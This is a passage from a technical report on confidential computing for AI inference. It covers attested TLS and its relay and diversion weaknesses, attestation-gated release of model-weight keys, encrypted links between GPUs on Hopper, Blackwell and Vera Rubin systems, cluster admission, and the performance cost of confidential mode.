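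CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended, but the software was fragile. When the team installed driver version 565 instead of the recommended 550, the virtual machine crashed. An operator may therefore be unable to install a newer driver as soon as a customer's policy requires one.

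## Connecting the client and releasing keys

A user who sends a prompt needs to know that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested CVM. On most large websites, it ends earlier, at a load balancer that decrypts requests and distributes them among many servers. The browser's padlock looks the same in both cases because it shows only that the other end holds a certificate for the right domain name. In confidential inference, the operator often controls both the domain and the load balancer, so the certificate doesn't protect the user from the operator.

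### When the CVM produces its evidence

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. In TLS 1.3, the current version, the client and server exchange Diffie–Hellman values, as the driver and the GPU do, and both compute a shared secret. The server then sends its certificate and signs a record of the exchange with the matching private key. From the shared secret and that record, both sides derive the application key, which encrypts the prompt and the answer. Because the certificate's private key is used only for signing, someone who steals it can impersonate the server in new connections but cannot decrypt old ones.

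Attested TLS adds a CVM's quote to this exchange. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led much of the 2026 research on its weaknesses. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) sorts the designs by when the hardware signs the evidence. The table adds a fourth option, which does not depend on TLS.

| Design | What the client learns | Main weakness |
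|---|---|---|
| Evidence signed before the handshake | A CVM with the right software held the certificate's key at some point | An attacker can replay old evidence |
| Evidence signed during the handshake | A CVM with the right software answered this client's request | The application key does not exist yet, so the evidence cannot refer to it |
| Evidence signed after the handshake | The CVM that produced the evidence is at the other end of this connection | The client has to hold back the prompt until the check is complete |
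| Each request encrypted to a key named in the quote | Only the holder of that key can read the request | A leaked key exposes every request encrypted to it |

With request-level encryption, the client checks the quote and then encrypts each prompt with the public key whose hash the quote contains. It includes a one-time public key so that the CVM can encrypt the answer. The load balancer can still terminate the TLS connection and route the request, and it can read the request's sender, time and length, but not its contents. In the first worked example, the model owner's key server used the same method to send the key that decrypts the weights.

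The public key in the quote is usually used for more than one connection. If the matching private key leaks, an operator who recorded earlier requests can decrypt them, so the CVM should replace the key pair often and delete the old private key. The operator can also resubmit a recorded request. The inference software should reject these duplicates, even though the operator could not read the second answer.

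An ordinary browser performs none of these checks. The user needs a client program that does, and has to trust that program.

### Connections to the wrong machine

*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes the replay and relay attacks in the previous section from diversion, in which the attacker redirects a connection to a compromised machine elsewhere.

An attacker can replay evidence that was signed before the handshake. A talk at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, showed an attacker reusing evidence stored in a certificate. A fresh nonce from the client prevents this.

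A nonce does not stop an attacker from diverting a client to another server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a protocol proposed at the IETF. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. Suppose a hospital uses a company's inference service, and the company publishes its CVM image. An attacker who has extracted the attestation key from one server anywhere in the world can sign a quote with the expected measurement and redirect the hospital's connection to that server, and every check will pass. One compromised machine therefore endangers every service that relies on the same kind of evidence.

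Checking an ordinary certificate as well as the quote would stop an outsider from doing this, but not the service's own operator, who can obtain a certificate for the domain.

### Seven bindings that did not stop a relay

The relay attack on attested TLS is catalogued as CVE-2026-33697. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied designs that sign the evidence during the handshake. They modelled TLS 1.3 and attestation in ProVerif, a program that searches for message sequences that would let an attacker break a stated security property. ProVerif treats the encryption itself as unbreakable, so any attack it finds is a flaw in the protocol's design. They started from a version that already resisted diversion.

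The property they tested was

client accepts (*ev*, *x*) and server issues (*ev*, *y*) ⟹ *x* = *y*

where *ev* is a piece of evidence, *x* is a secret that the client holds and *y* is the corresponding secret inside the CVM. If *x* and *y* can differ, the client may accept genuine evidence while sharing its keys with somebody else. The researchers tested this for three secrets. Level 1 is the Diffie–Hellman shared secret, level 2 is the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message, and level 3 is the application key. A design that reaches level 3 also reaches the other two. Level 3 matters most to the user because the application key protects the prompt.

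Designers had used the quote's 64-byte user data field in different ways to link the quote to the connection. The researchers tested seven.

| | What the CVM puts in the quote | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number that every TLS client sends | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | – |
| 3 | The "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message | – |
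| 4 | The server's public key | – |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's revised design |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft IETF standard |

All seven allowed a relay. The nonces and the early exporter depend only on the client's first message, so an attacker can forward that message to a genuine CVM and get back a quote with the right values. Adding the server's public key makes the attack harder because the attacker also needs the matching private key.

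Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in CVMs, used the nonce and the public key. With a stolen key, a relay against its old design goes like this:

1. The client opens a connection and sends a nonce. The host intercepts it and passes the nonce to the genuine CVM.
2. The CVM generates a new key pair and obtains a quote containing a hash of the nonce and the public key. It puts the quote in a certificate and sends that back.
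3. The host carries out its own Diffie–Hellman exchange with the client. It presents the CVM's certificate and signs the handshake with the stolen private key.
4. The client checks the nonce, the public key, the measurement and both signatures. All are correct.
5. The client encrypts the prompt with an application key that it shares with the host.

The quote does not depend on the Diffie–Hellman exchange, so the client cannot tell whether the host carried it out. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence must include something derived from a secret that only the two ends share. They also doubt that any design signing evidence only during the handshake can reach level 3, because the application key depends on later messages.

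The model covers connections in which only the server proves its identity and the two sides share no key beforehand. The researchers published the model but not their working attack code, to avoid helping attackers.

### How an attacker could get the private key

According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker must first extract the temporary TLS key from a Cocos AI machine. This could be done through physical access, side channels or flaws in how processors run instructions ahead of time. Cocos AI made a new key for each connection, so the attacker also had to extract the key before the client timed out.

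Sardar and colleagues list other ways the key could leak. An operator might supply it to the CVM from outside, or a bug in the server software might expose it. The CVM might also generate a predictable key. Because of a fault, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, and certain encryption software can use those numbers to make keys. A valid quote would not reveal the problem, because the hardware signs a hash of the public key without checking how the CVM generated the key.

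Sardar and colleagues compare the flaw's severity score, 7.5 out of 10, with scores of 5.9 or less for several hardware attacks. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. The relay on Cocos AI needs a leaked key, and a hardware attack is one way to get it, so the higher-scoring attack may depend on a lower-scoring one. Their list of related advisories also includes a critical one about a fault other than a relay, in which Contrast's software fails to detect some substituted program images.

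### What the makers changed

The researchers first contacted a vendor in October 2025 and informed the IETF in January 2026. The CVE followed in March.

| Project | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Version 0.9.0 requests evidence after the handshake |
| Privasys | Archived its in-handshake code and moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived in July |
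| Draft IETF standard for attested TLS | Its authors withdrew it in July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's Private Processing | Revised its design to use an attestation nonce and the public key; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

Meta's original design had passed an outside security review. *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina), Cocos AI's response to the findings, notes that the security firm Trail of Bits did not find the relay attack and had not used formal methods.

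Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe Cocos AI's new design. The client and the CVM complete a normal TLS handshake, and the client then sends a nonce over the encrypted connection. Both sides use a TLS exporter, a function that derives new values from a connection's secrets, and the CVM puts this in its quote:

Hash( public key, Exporter( label, nonce ) )

A relay has two connections, one between the client and the host and another between the host and the CVM. They have different secrets, so they produce different exported values. The client calculates the value for its own connection, finds a different value in the quote, and rejects the quote, even if the host has a stolen signing key.

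Oina and Miladinovic say the design reaches level 2. This may understate its strength, because TLS 1.3 derives the exporter and the application key from the same stage of the handshake.

Even a sound binding works only if the verifier checks it. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two more advisories about its in-handshake code, both rated critical. According to one, the client could accept an AMD report in which the binding field was empty or missing.

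### Whether the hardware is at fault

Van Lare (2026) wrote *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* in response to headlines suggesting that confidential computing was broken. Van Lare, an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues that the flaw lies in one way of linking evidence to a connection, and that the processors still isolate memory and produce genuine quotes.

This is correct for designs that put only a nonce in the quote, because the attacker can forward the nonce and return the evidence without any hardware protection failing. The distinction is less clear for Cocos AI. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their old protocol was secure if the private key never left the TEE. The relay then requires some other failure, quite possibly in the hardware, and the protocol makes the damage from that failure worse. Van Lare does not mention this condition.

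How much worse depends on what the attacker can extract. An attacker who can read all of a CVM's memory can take the prompts directly, without a relay. But a side channel may leak little besides a short signing key, which software uses in a regular and recognisable way. With the old design, that key is enough for the attacker to receive whole prompts.

Van Lare recommends attesting each CVM first and giving a shared secret only to those that pass. The endpoints then use the secret to set up their connection, which would stop the relay described above because an impostor without the secret cannot take part. However, the usual way to deliver the secret is to encrypt it with a public key from the quote, so an attacker with the matching private key could decrypt it. A server whose attestation key had leaked could also pass the check and receive the secret. If many CVMs share the secret, one leak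 would affect all of them, whereas a leaked temporary TLS key affects one connection. The pattern is useful for giving secrets to servers, but it moves the binding problem to the earlier step of delivering the secret.

### Proposed repairs

In Sardar's own proposal, as in Cocos AI's new design, the CVM produces evidence after the handshake, and that evidence includes an exported value. The server also signs with a long-term key that identifies its owner, which addresses diversion. In April 2026 Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach, but a formal proof was still in progress.

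*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which leaves the server's TLS software unchanged. A gate on the client lets the first handshake message through but holds back everything after it, including the prompt, until the CVM supplies valid evidence that the server's Diffie–Hellman value came from protected software. An attacker with only a stolen signing key should fail, because the application key depends on a secret number that never left the CVM. Attestation runs alongside the handshake, which should save time.

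*TEE Anchor* (2026) relies on knowing which organisation owns the machine. It treats a quote that includes the server's certificate as robust, and argues that diverting a connection is a threat only if the connection reaches a machine open to physical attack. Sardar and colleagues disagree, because keys can also leak without physical access. The vulnerability database supports them on this point.

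Reddy (2026) announced a draft standard for linking evidence to a server's private key, because verifiers often check the two separately and an attacker can substitute one. This closes a real gap, but if the standard only names the key in the evidence, the seven-way comparison suggests that it would fail if that key leaked.

Despite its name, *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) solves a different problem, which arises in Intel's SGX when an ordinary program outside the enclave calls the protected code inside. A dishonest program can alter the inputs or call functions in the wrong order, and the enclave's attestation will still be valid. PRA-TLS adds a small trusted program that measures the calling application each time it uses the enclave. The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar in purpose to ProVerif, and built a prototype. The design trusts the server's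 Linux kernel, which a customer cannot do if the host is hostile. In a CVM, the application already runs inside the protected area, so PRA-TLS adds little for hosted inference.

The IETF set up the SEAT working group to standardise attested TLS. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first group in the IETF's history with formal analysis in its charter. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft from June, sets out what a solution must achieve but leaves the protocol to other documents. One proposal combines evidence during the handshake with further checks afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later checks make the earlier one unnecessary, because most services need repeated attestation anyway. Sardar co-authored the competing proposal, which attests only after the handshake. The first proposal was still a work in progress in September 2026.

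### Releasing the key to the weights

A model owner often has to start the same service on many machines and restart it after failures, so delivering the weights by hand each time is not workable. The owner instead encrypts the weights once, stores the ciphertext wherever is convenient, and gives the decryption key to a key broker. The broker is the key server from the earlier examples with a written policy, and it releases the key only to machines whose evidence meets that policy.

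Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a version for a model that a customer runs on its own infrastructure. The broker itself runs in a CVM. The customer can copy the encrypted files but never holds the key.

Confidential AI found that an ordinary quote could not distinguish one container (a packaged program) from another. Its machines load containers after starting, so containers on the same machine have the same launch measurement. A container that only writes logs could have requested the model's key, so the company had to add each workload's identity to the evidence. That identity includes the program's code and the command used to start it, since a harmless program might write the weights to an unprotected disk if started with different settings.

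### An example policy

Suppose the model owner from the earlier examples writes the following policy for an AMD server with an H100. The values are invented.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| CPU quote | Valid signature, with a certificate chain to AMD and no revoked certificates |
| CVM measurement | 7c1e…a94f, from an image that also fixes the contents of the disk with the NVIDIA driver |
| CPU firmware | The owner's minimum version or later |
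| CVM debugging | Off |
| GPU report | Valid signature, no revoked certificates, all measurements correct |
| GPU firmware | From driver release 580.65.06 or later |
| GPU mode | Confidential mode on, devtools off |
| Workload | Approved container and start-up command |
| Nonce | Issued within the last 60 seconds and never used before |

The broker sends the nonce d27a…61b8. Software in the CVM creates a key pair, obtains a GPU report with that nonce, and requests a quote with this value in its 64-byte field:

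SHA-512( nonce, public key, GPU report, workload identity )

The broker receives all four items with the quote, recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. It then checks every line of the policy. If every check passes, it encrypts the key for the weights with the public key, as in the first worked example. The argument that the report comes from the CVM's own GPU depends on the measured driver, as in the previous section.

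Suppose the GPU reports outdated firmware, from driver release 535.104.05. The signature is valid and the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values for that release, so the only reason to refuse the keys is that the firmware is older than the owner's minimum version. The operator can update the driver and try again. On the CPU side, AMD derives the key that signs the quote partly from the firmware version, so old firmware cannot produce a quote that verifies as coming from a newer version unless the chip's secrets have leaked.

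If the operator starts the approved image with debugging on, the code is unchanged, so the measurement is still 7c1e…a94f and the signature is valid. The quote records the debug setting in a separate field, which the broker has to check. The GPU needs its own check, because a CVM with debugging off can be attached to a GPU in devtools mode.

Suppose the operator saved a GPU report yesterday, then switched the GPU out of confidential mode, and now replays the old report. The report contains yesterday's nonce, so the broker refuses it and issues a new nonce. If the operator also replays yesterday's CPU quote, the quote's 64-byte field does not match the new nonce either.

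A broker that fails to check the nonce on a quote may accept an old one. Encrypting the weights' key to the CVM that produced the quote limits the damage, because if that CVM has shut down, the private key needed for decryption should no longer exist. But if the private key leaked before the shutdown, whoever has it could decrypt the weights' key.

A policy can also restrict release to particular processors. Miladinovic and colleagues list the chip's identifier among the fields a Cocos AI customer can check, along with firmware versions and the CVM's settings. The owner then needs a trustworthy list of identifiers, and participants in the SEAT discussions have asked where a verifier would get one.

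The broker cannot take back a key it has released, so if NVIDIA revokes a firmware version a week later, machines that already have the weights will continue to run. The owner can require them to attest again at regular intervals and have the inference software erase the weights if they fail, but this works only if the measured software does so and the host has not extracted the key in the meantime. Replacing the encryption key protects future copies of the model, but anyone who kept both the old ciphertext and the old key can still decrypt that copy.

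## Protecting a model spread over several GPUs and machines

The example policy in the previous section released a key to a server with one H100. Larger models do not fit on one GPU, so operators divide them among several. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results for every token, and anyone who can read those exchanges may be able to infer the prompt. The links between GPUs therefore need protection too.

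### How much memory a large model needs

In its 2026 tests of confidential mode, NVIDIA used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights. The version it ran stores each weight in one byte, so the weights take up about 397 gigabytes. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, but which ones it uses changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in memory.

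The KV cache needs space as well. For every token, each layer that keeps a cache stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each of its "heads":

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per list × bytes per number

Suppose that 15 layers keep a cache and each has 2 heads. If each head stores a key list and a value list of 256 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 30,720 bytes per token. NVIDIA's heaviest test ran 256 requests at once, each with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, so the cache would reach 256 × 9,216 × 30,720 bytes, or about 72 gigabytes. Models that keep a cache in every layer can need several times more.

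The model needs about 470 gigabytes of GPU memory in total. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least four of them. Even a single new NVIDIA Rubin GPU, with up to 288 gigabytes, would be too small.

A common way to divide a model is to give each GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs combine their partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and chips called NVSwitches route the traffic. The weights normally stay in place after loading, so an eavesdropper on NVLink threatens the user's prompt more directly than the model owner's weights.

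### Hopper's unencrypted links

In the H100's original confidential mode, each CVM can have only one GPU. One server can run several such CVMs, according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, but their GPUs cannot exchange data directly.

NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier*, the documentation for a verification tool, explains that adding more GPUs was difficult because Hopper's NVLink has no encryption of its own. A copy engine would have to encrypt all data leaving one GPU, and another would have to decrypt it on arrival. Because this would slow some workloads, NVIDIA decided to trust NVLink instead.

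NVIDIA released Protected PCIe mode for general use in April 2025. It assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server to one confidential virtual machine (CVM). Data is still encrypted when it crosses PCIe between the CVM and the GPUs, but not when it crosses NVLink between GPUs.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read the NVLink traffic. It lists three obstacles: equipment for decoding NVIDIA's proprietary link may be hard to get, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the changes might disturb the signal enough for a user to notice. These obstacles make an attack harder, but an operator who owns the server has plenty of time to overcome them. The reply describes the mode as an explicit trade-off between performance and security.

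The mode is also inflexible. NVIDIA supports it only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs, so a model that needs only four H200s has to occupy all eight. The CVM has to restart to get new session keys.

### Blackwell's encrypted links

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*.

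NVIDIA described this feature before customers could use it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that a CVM could have up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes still limited Blackwell to one GPU per CVM. A forum user who started a CVM with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear and learned support would come in a later release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590.

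NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers list multi-GPU support for the B200 in version 1.0.0 and for the B300 in version 1.1.0. As on Hopper, all the GPUs in a multi-GPU server must be assigned to a single CVM.

Blackwell also takes control of the switches away from the CVM, which controls them on Hopper. In *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, Nertney (2026) installs Fabric Manager, the program that configures Blackwell's switches, on the host, although it can also run in a separate virtual machine. A hostile host could therefore interrupt the links. If each switch decrypts and re-encrypts the data, a host that compromised a switch could also read it, so the switch firmware has to be trustworthy. If only the receiving GPU decrypts, the switch handles only ciphertext and can stay outside the trusted computing base. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the NVLink pathway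 is encrypted but do not specify which design NVIDIA uses.

### Vera Rubin and the protected rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. When NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the rack would encrypt every bus across the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink network. NVIDIA's earlier Blackwell racks could not offer this because their Grace CPUs do not support confidential computing. NVIDIA lists Vera as supporting it.

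The rack entered production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Whether customers can use its confidential mode is less clear. NVIDIA states on its product page that Rubin supports confidential computing, but the list of supported platforms cited there includes only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. In a talk that June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system was a challenge, and they named relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still faces. Until NVIDIA publishes a supported configuration, customers should treat rack-scale protection as announced rather than available.

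| System | Encrypted links | Attested | Trusted without encryption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | CVM to GPU | CVM and GPU | GPU memory | Shipped |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | CVM to GPUs | CVM, eight GPUs, four switches | GPU memory, NVLink and switches | Shipped |
| Blackwell B200 and B300, multi-GPU | CVM to GPUs, and NVLink | CVM and GPUs | GPU memory, and possibly data inside the switches | Shipped |
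| Vera Rubin NVL72 | All links between CPUs and GPUs | The whole rack, as planned | Not yet documented | Hardware in production; confidential mode not on the supported list |

### Attesting the switches

Hopper's switches handle plaintext, so a verifier has to check them as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA's tool for Protected PCIe runs inside the CVM and works in this order:

1. It counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is in the right mode.
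2. It collects and verifies attestation reports from all the GPUs.
3. If they pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. If those pass too, it checks that the devices are connected in the expected arrangement.
5. It sets the GPUs' ready state.

The fourth step is needed because a genuine switch in another server could supply a valid report. The current version of the tool, described in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, lets the user supply one nonce for both the GPU and the switch evidence. But as with the CPU and GPU, a shared nonce does not show that the devices are in the same server. The CPU quote must cover this tool as well as the local GPU verifier.

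If the operator replaces one of the eight GPUs with one in ordinary mode, the first step fails and the tool does not set the ready state, so the other seven GPUs sit idle too. This strictness is necessary because a compromised GPU would hold an eighth of the weights and receive intermediate results from every prompt. It might also reach the rest of the weights, because NVLink can let one GPU read another's memory.

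The same strictness makes large groups fragile. If each device worked 99.5% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all twelve GPUs and switches would be working at once 94% of the time. For the 108 CPUs and GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, the figure would be 58%. According to NVIDIA's general driver notes, a rack can keep running at lower bandwidth after losing one switch tray. A verifier that expects the full arrangement would still reject it, so the relying party would have to specify in its policy which incomplete arrangements are acceptable.

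The verifier also has more to check in a rack, because each switch tray is a small computer. For the trays in its GB200 racks, NVIDIA lists separate signed measurements for the switch firmware, the management controller, a programmable chip and the start-up firmware. A TPM also supplies a quote for the operating system's bootloaders.

### Sending data between servers

A busy service runs on many servers, and some models need more than one. Between servers, data usually crosses an ordinary network. In confidential mode, network cards cannot fetch data straight from GPU memory, so the data takes a longer route:

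1. The first GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a staging buffer.
2. The first CVM decrypts it in private memory, then encrypts it again for its connection to the second CVM.
3. The network carries the ciphertext.
4. The second CVM decrypts the data, encrypts it for its own GPU and writes it to another staging buffer.
5. The second GPU decrypts it.

Each transfer therefore involves three encryptions and three decryptions.

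This matters most for services that split inference between two groups of servers. One group processes prompts, which takes a lot of computation at once. The other generates answers token by token, which depends more on memory speed. The operator can choose suitable hardware for each group, but the first group has to send every prompt's KV cache to the second. With the illustrative values above, the cache for an 8,192-token prompt is about 252 megabytes, while the prompt, stored as token numbers, is 33 kilobytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second network link would take 20 milliseconds to carry the cache, before any delay from encryption.

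The cache needs as much protection as the prompt. The sending CVM should check that the receiving CVM and its GPUs have passed attestation. It should also link each cache to its request and model version. Otherwise an operator-controlled scheduler could attach one user's cache to another user's request, and the second user might receive an answer based on the first user's text.

Faster network encryption will not necessarily remove the extra steps. According to Tech Edition, NVIDIA says its DOCA software can encrypt traffic from Vera Rubin racks at up to 800 gigabits a second. If a network processor does the encryption, it receives the plaintext first, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

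### Admitting machines to a cluster

Many operators run large services with Kubernetes, software that starts programs on a group of servers and replaces programs that fail. Its control plane decides which server runs each program. In a rented cluster, the cloud company often runs the control plane outside any CVM, so the customer cannot attest it. The control plane could start a malicious program next to the model or add an unprotected server to the cluster.

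*C8s* proposes letting the control plane schedule work without giving it access to secrets. Kubernetes groups containers into "pods". By default, the design runs each pod in its own CVM, but it can also run a whole server, or node, as one CVM containing several pods. A certificate service, which runs in CVMs of its own, admits new members:

1. At installation, the cluster's operator checks the certificate service's attestation and signs a list of approved measurements.
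2. When the control plane starts a new CVM, software inside generates a key pair.
3. The certificate service checks the CVM's evidence against the approved list, along with the GPU's evidence on a GPU server. As in key release, the evidence includes a hash of the public key.
4. If everything passes, the service issues a certificate for that key, valid for a matter of hours.
5. Other members accept connections only from holders of such certificates.

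An unprotected server cannot get a certificate, so the other members do not send it prompts or KV caches. Software inside the trust boundary also checks each container against a signed policy before starting it, so the control plane cannot add a malicious container.

Members must pass attestation again to renew their certificates. If the operator removes a flawed image from the list, machines already running it remain members until their certificates expire, possibly hours later. Anyone who steals a member's private key can also impersonate that member until its certificate expires, because other members check the certificate and do not ask for new evidence.

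*C8s* recommends one CVM per node when several pods need to share a GPU. It lists NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service as one sharing method, but driver 580 did not support it in confidential mode. Whether to use one CVM per node matters less for a model that fills eight GPUs, because NVIDIA requires all eight to belong to one CVM and the model's pod therefore takes the whole server either way.

### Verifying a service whose machines change

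A client cannot easily check every machine in such a cluster, because the machines may change between requests. Under *C8s*, the client first attests the certificate service and obtains its public key and the list of approved measurements. It then connects to a router, which also runs in a CVM and forwards requests to available members.

The hardware cannot sign reports fast enough to answer a new nonce for every request. Instead, the certificate service signs the current time, and the router includes that signature in its attestation report. The client checks that the signed time is recent (typically within minutes), that the measurement is on the list, and that the report names the public key used for the connection. The router can show the same report to every client until the signed time is too old.

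If one of 100 model servers fails and Kubernetes starts a replacement, the new server must pass attestation before the router will send it a prompt. The client does not have to do anything.

This arrangement is convenient, but the client never sees evidence about the server that processes its prompt. An attacker who obtained the certificate service's signing key could admit unprotected machines. A dishonest operator could add an image that leaks prompts to the approved list. Clients should compare the list with measurements from a source they trust, because they can see only the current and previous versions, and a full history is still future work.

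A client that does not trust the router can encrypt the prompt itself, once, with a new key and attach a copy of that key for each server, encrypted so that only that server can read it. Each copy adds about 64 bytes, or 6.4 kilobytes for 100 servers. A server that joined after the client last fetched the public keys cannot read the request, so the client has to fetch them again regularly.

### Administrators inside the virtual machine

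An administrator may be able to get into a machine after it has passed attestation. The Kubernetes command `kubectl exec` runs a program inside a running container. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, warn that it can give a cluster administrator full control inside a CVM. This does not change the launch measurement. *C8s* does not include the command in its table of attacks by a compromised control plane.

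EnclaveX, built by Schambach and colleagues, gives secrets to one approved application instead of the whole CVM. The user first attests a configuration service, which runs in its own TEE, and gives it a policy. When the CVM starts, a module in its kernel has the GPU attested and sends the CPU and GPU evidence to the service. If both pass, the service gives the module a signing key. The module then hashes the application and signs the hash, and the service releases the secrets only if the hash matches the policy. An administrator can still open a command line, but it receives no keys because it is a different program. The kernel also blocks the usual ways of copying an application's memory.

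The researchers tested the system on a server with one H200. Attesting the CVM and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs, and attesting the application added 0.015 seconds. The standard deviation of the added time was ten times its average, so at least one run must have taken far longer than the rest. The prototype did not fully verify Intel's signature, because the system was a pre-production model, and it ignored GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise. The researchers installed the module's signing key by hand.

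EnclaveX does not encrypt the application's memory separately from the rest of the CVM, so an administrator who exploited a bug in the CVM's kernel could still read the prompts and keys. A simpler precaution is to build an image that refuses remote commands and include that setting in the measurement, although the operator's engineers would lose a convenient way to diagnose faults.

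## Measuring and reducing the performance cost

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's calculations, which use unencrypted data in its own memory. It slows communication much more, both between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs. The loss of throughput (tokens per second) therefore depends on how often a service's software makes these devices communicate. Published losses range from about 1% to more than 50%.

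In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed large matrix multiplications on a B300 and found that confidential mode slowed them by 0.2%. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing services. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) found that GPU programs on an H100 took 0.48% longer on average in confidential mode across a set of standard benchmarks. Programs that relied on unified memory were an exception, running 189 times slower on average because unified memory's transfers were encrypted.

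### Paired tests on eight B200s

For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid ran each workload twice on a server with eight B200s, using the same disks and model files. One run used an Intel TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode, and the other used an ordinary virtual machine with the mode off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services.

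In confidential mode, well-configured inference lost 1 to 3% of its throughput. With stock settings the loss was 30 to 40%, and training took about 10 to 13% longer. The mode also reserved 700 megabytes of each GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory, leaving slightly less for the KV cache.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to two delays. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes longer, by an amount that does not depend on how much work the command starts. Traffic between GPUs also slows down, and this delay grows with the volume of data.

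### The cost of each command

To produce a token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of commands called launches. Each launch starts one small GPU program, such as a matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode.

They attribute the increase to the encrypted command channel, but encryption itself may be a small part of it. Yang and colleagues traced launches on an H100 and found many extra calls from the CVM to the host, partly to set up shared memory. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also found that most of the delay came before the encryption. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference.

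Asad and Grunseid then built a simplified version of the work a language model does for each token. It has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus a final layer, and needs about 181 launches. They ran it both with separate launches and as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU programs that the CPU can start with one command.

| How the CPU starts the work | Normal | Confidential | Difference |
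|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

Confidential mode made the step 2.4 times as long with separate launches, but only 4% longer with the graph. The calculations were the same, so nearly all of the slowdown came from the way the CPU submitted them.

### Why 12 microseconds per launch is too low

Multiplying 181 launches by 12 microseconds gives 2,172 microseconds, which leaves about 1,540 of the measured difference unexplained.

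Overlap between the CPU and the GPU makes the gap harder to explain. Normally, the CPU takes about 624 microseconds to issue all 181 launches (181 × 3.45), while the GPU takes about 2,500 microseconds to do the work. The CPU can therefore issue most launches while the GPU is busy with earlier ones. In confidential mode, issuing them takes about 2,842 microseconds (181 × 15.7), so the GPU runs out of work and waits. But even with no overlap, the step would take only 2,500 + 2,842 = 5,342 microseconds, about 1,000 microseconds less than the measured time.

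The most likely explanation is that the added time per launch is greater in a long series than the 12-microsecond measurement suggests. The difference Asad and Grunseid measured works out at 20.5 microseconds per launch. Verma and Drean sent launches one after another on a B300, waiting only at the end, and found that the time per launch rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, an increase of 18.6. Over 181 launches, that increase would add about 3,370 microseconds, or nine-tenths of the difference Asad and Grunseid measured.

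Yang and colleagues' H100 results suggest where the extra time comes from. In confidential mode, issuing a launch took 1.42 times as long, the wait between launches was 1.43 times as long, and the wait before a GPU program started was 2.32 times as long. They found that launch delays dominate when GPU programs are short. The programs in Asad and Grunseid's test averaged about 14 microseconds, less than the time needed to launch one in confidential mode.

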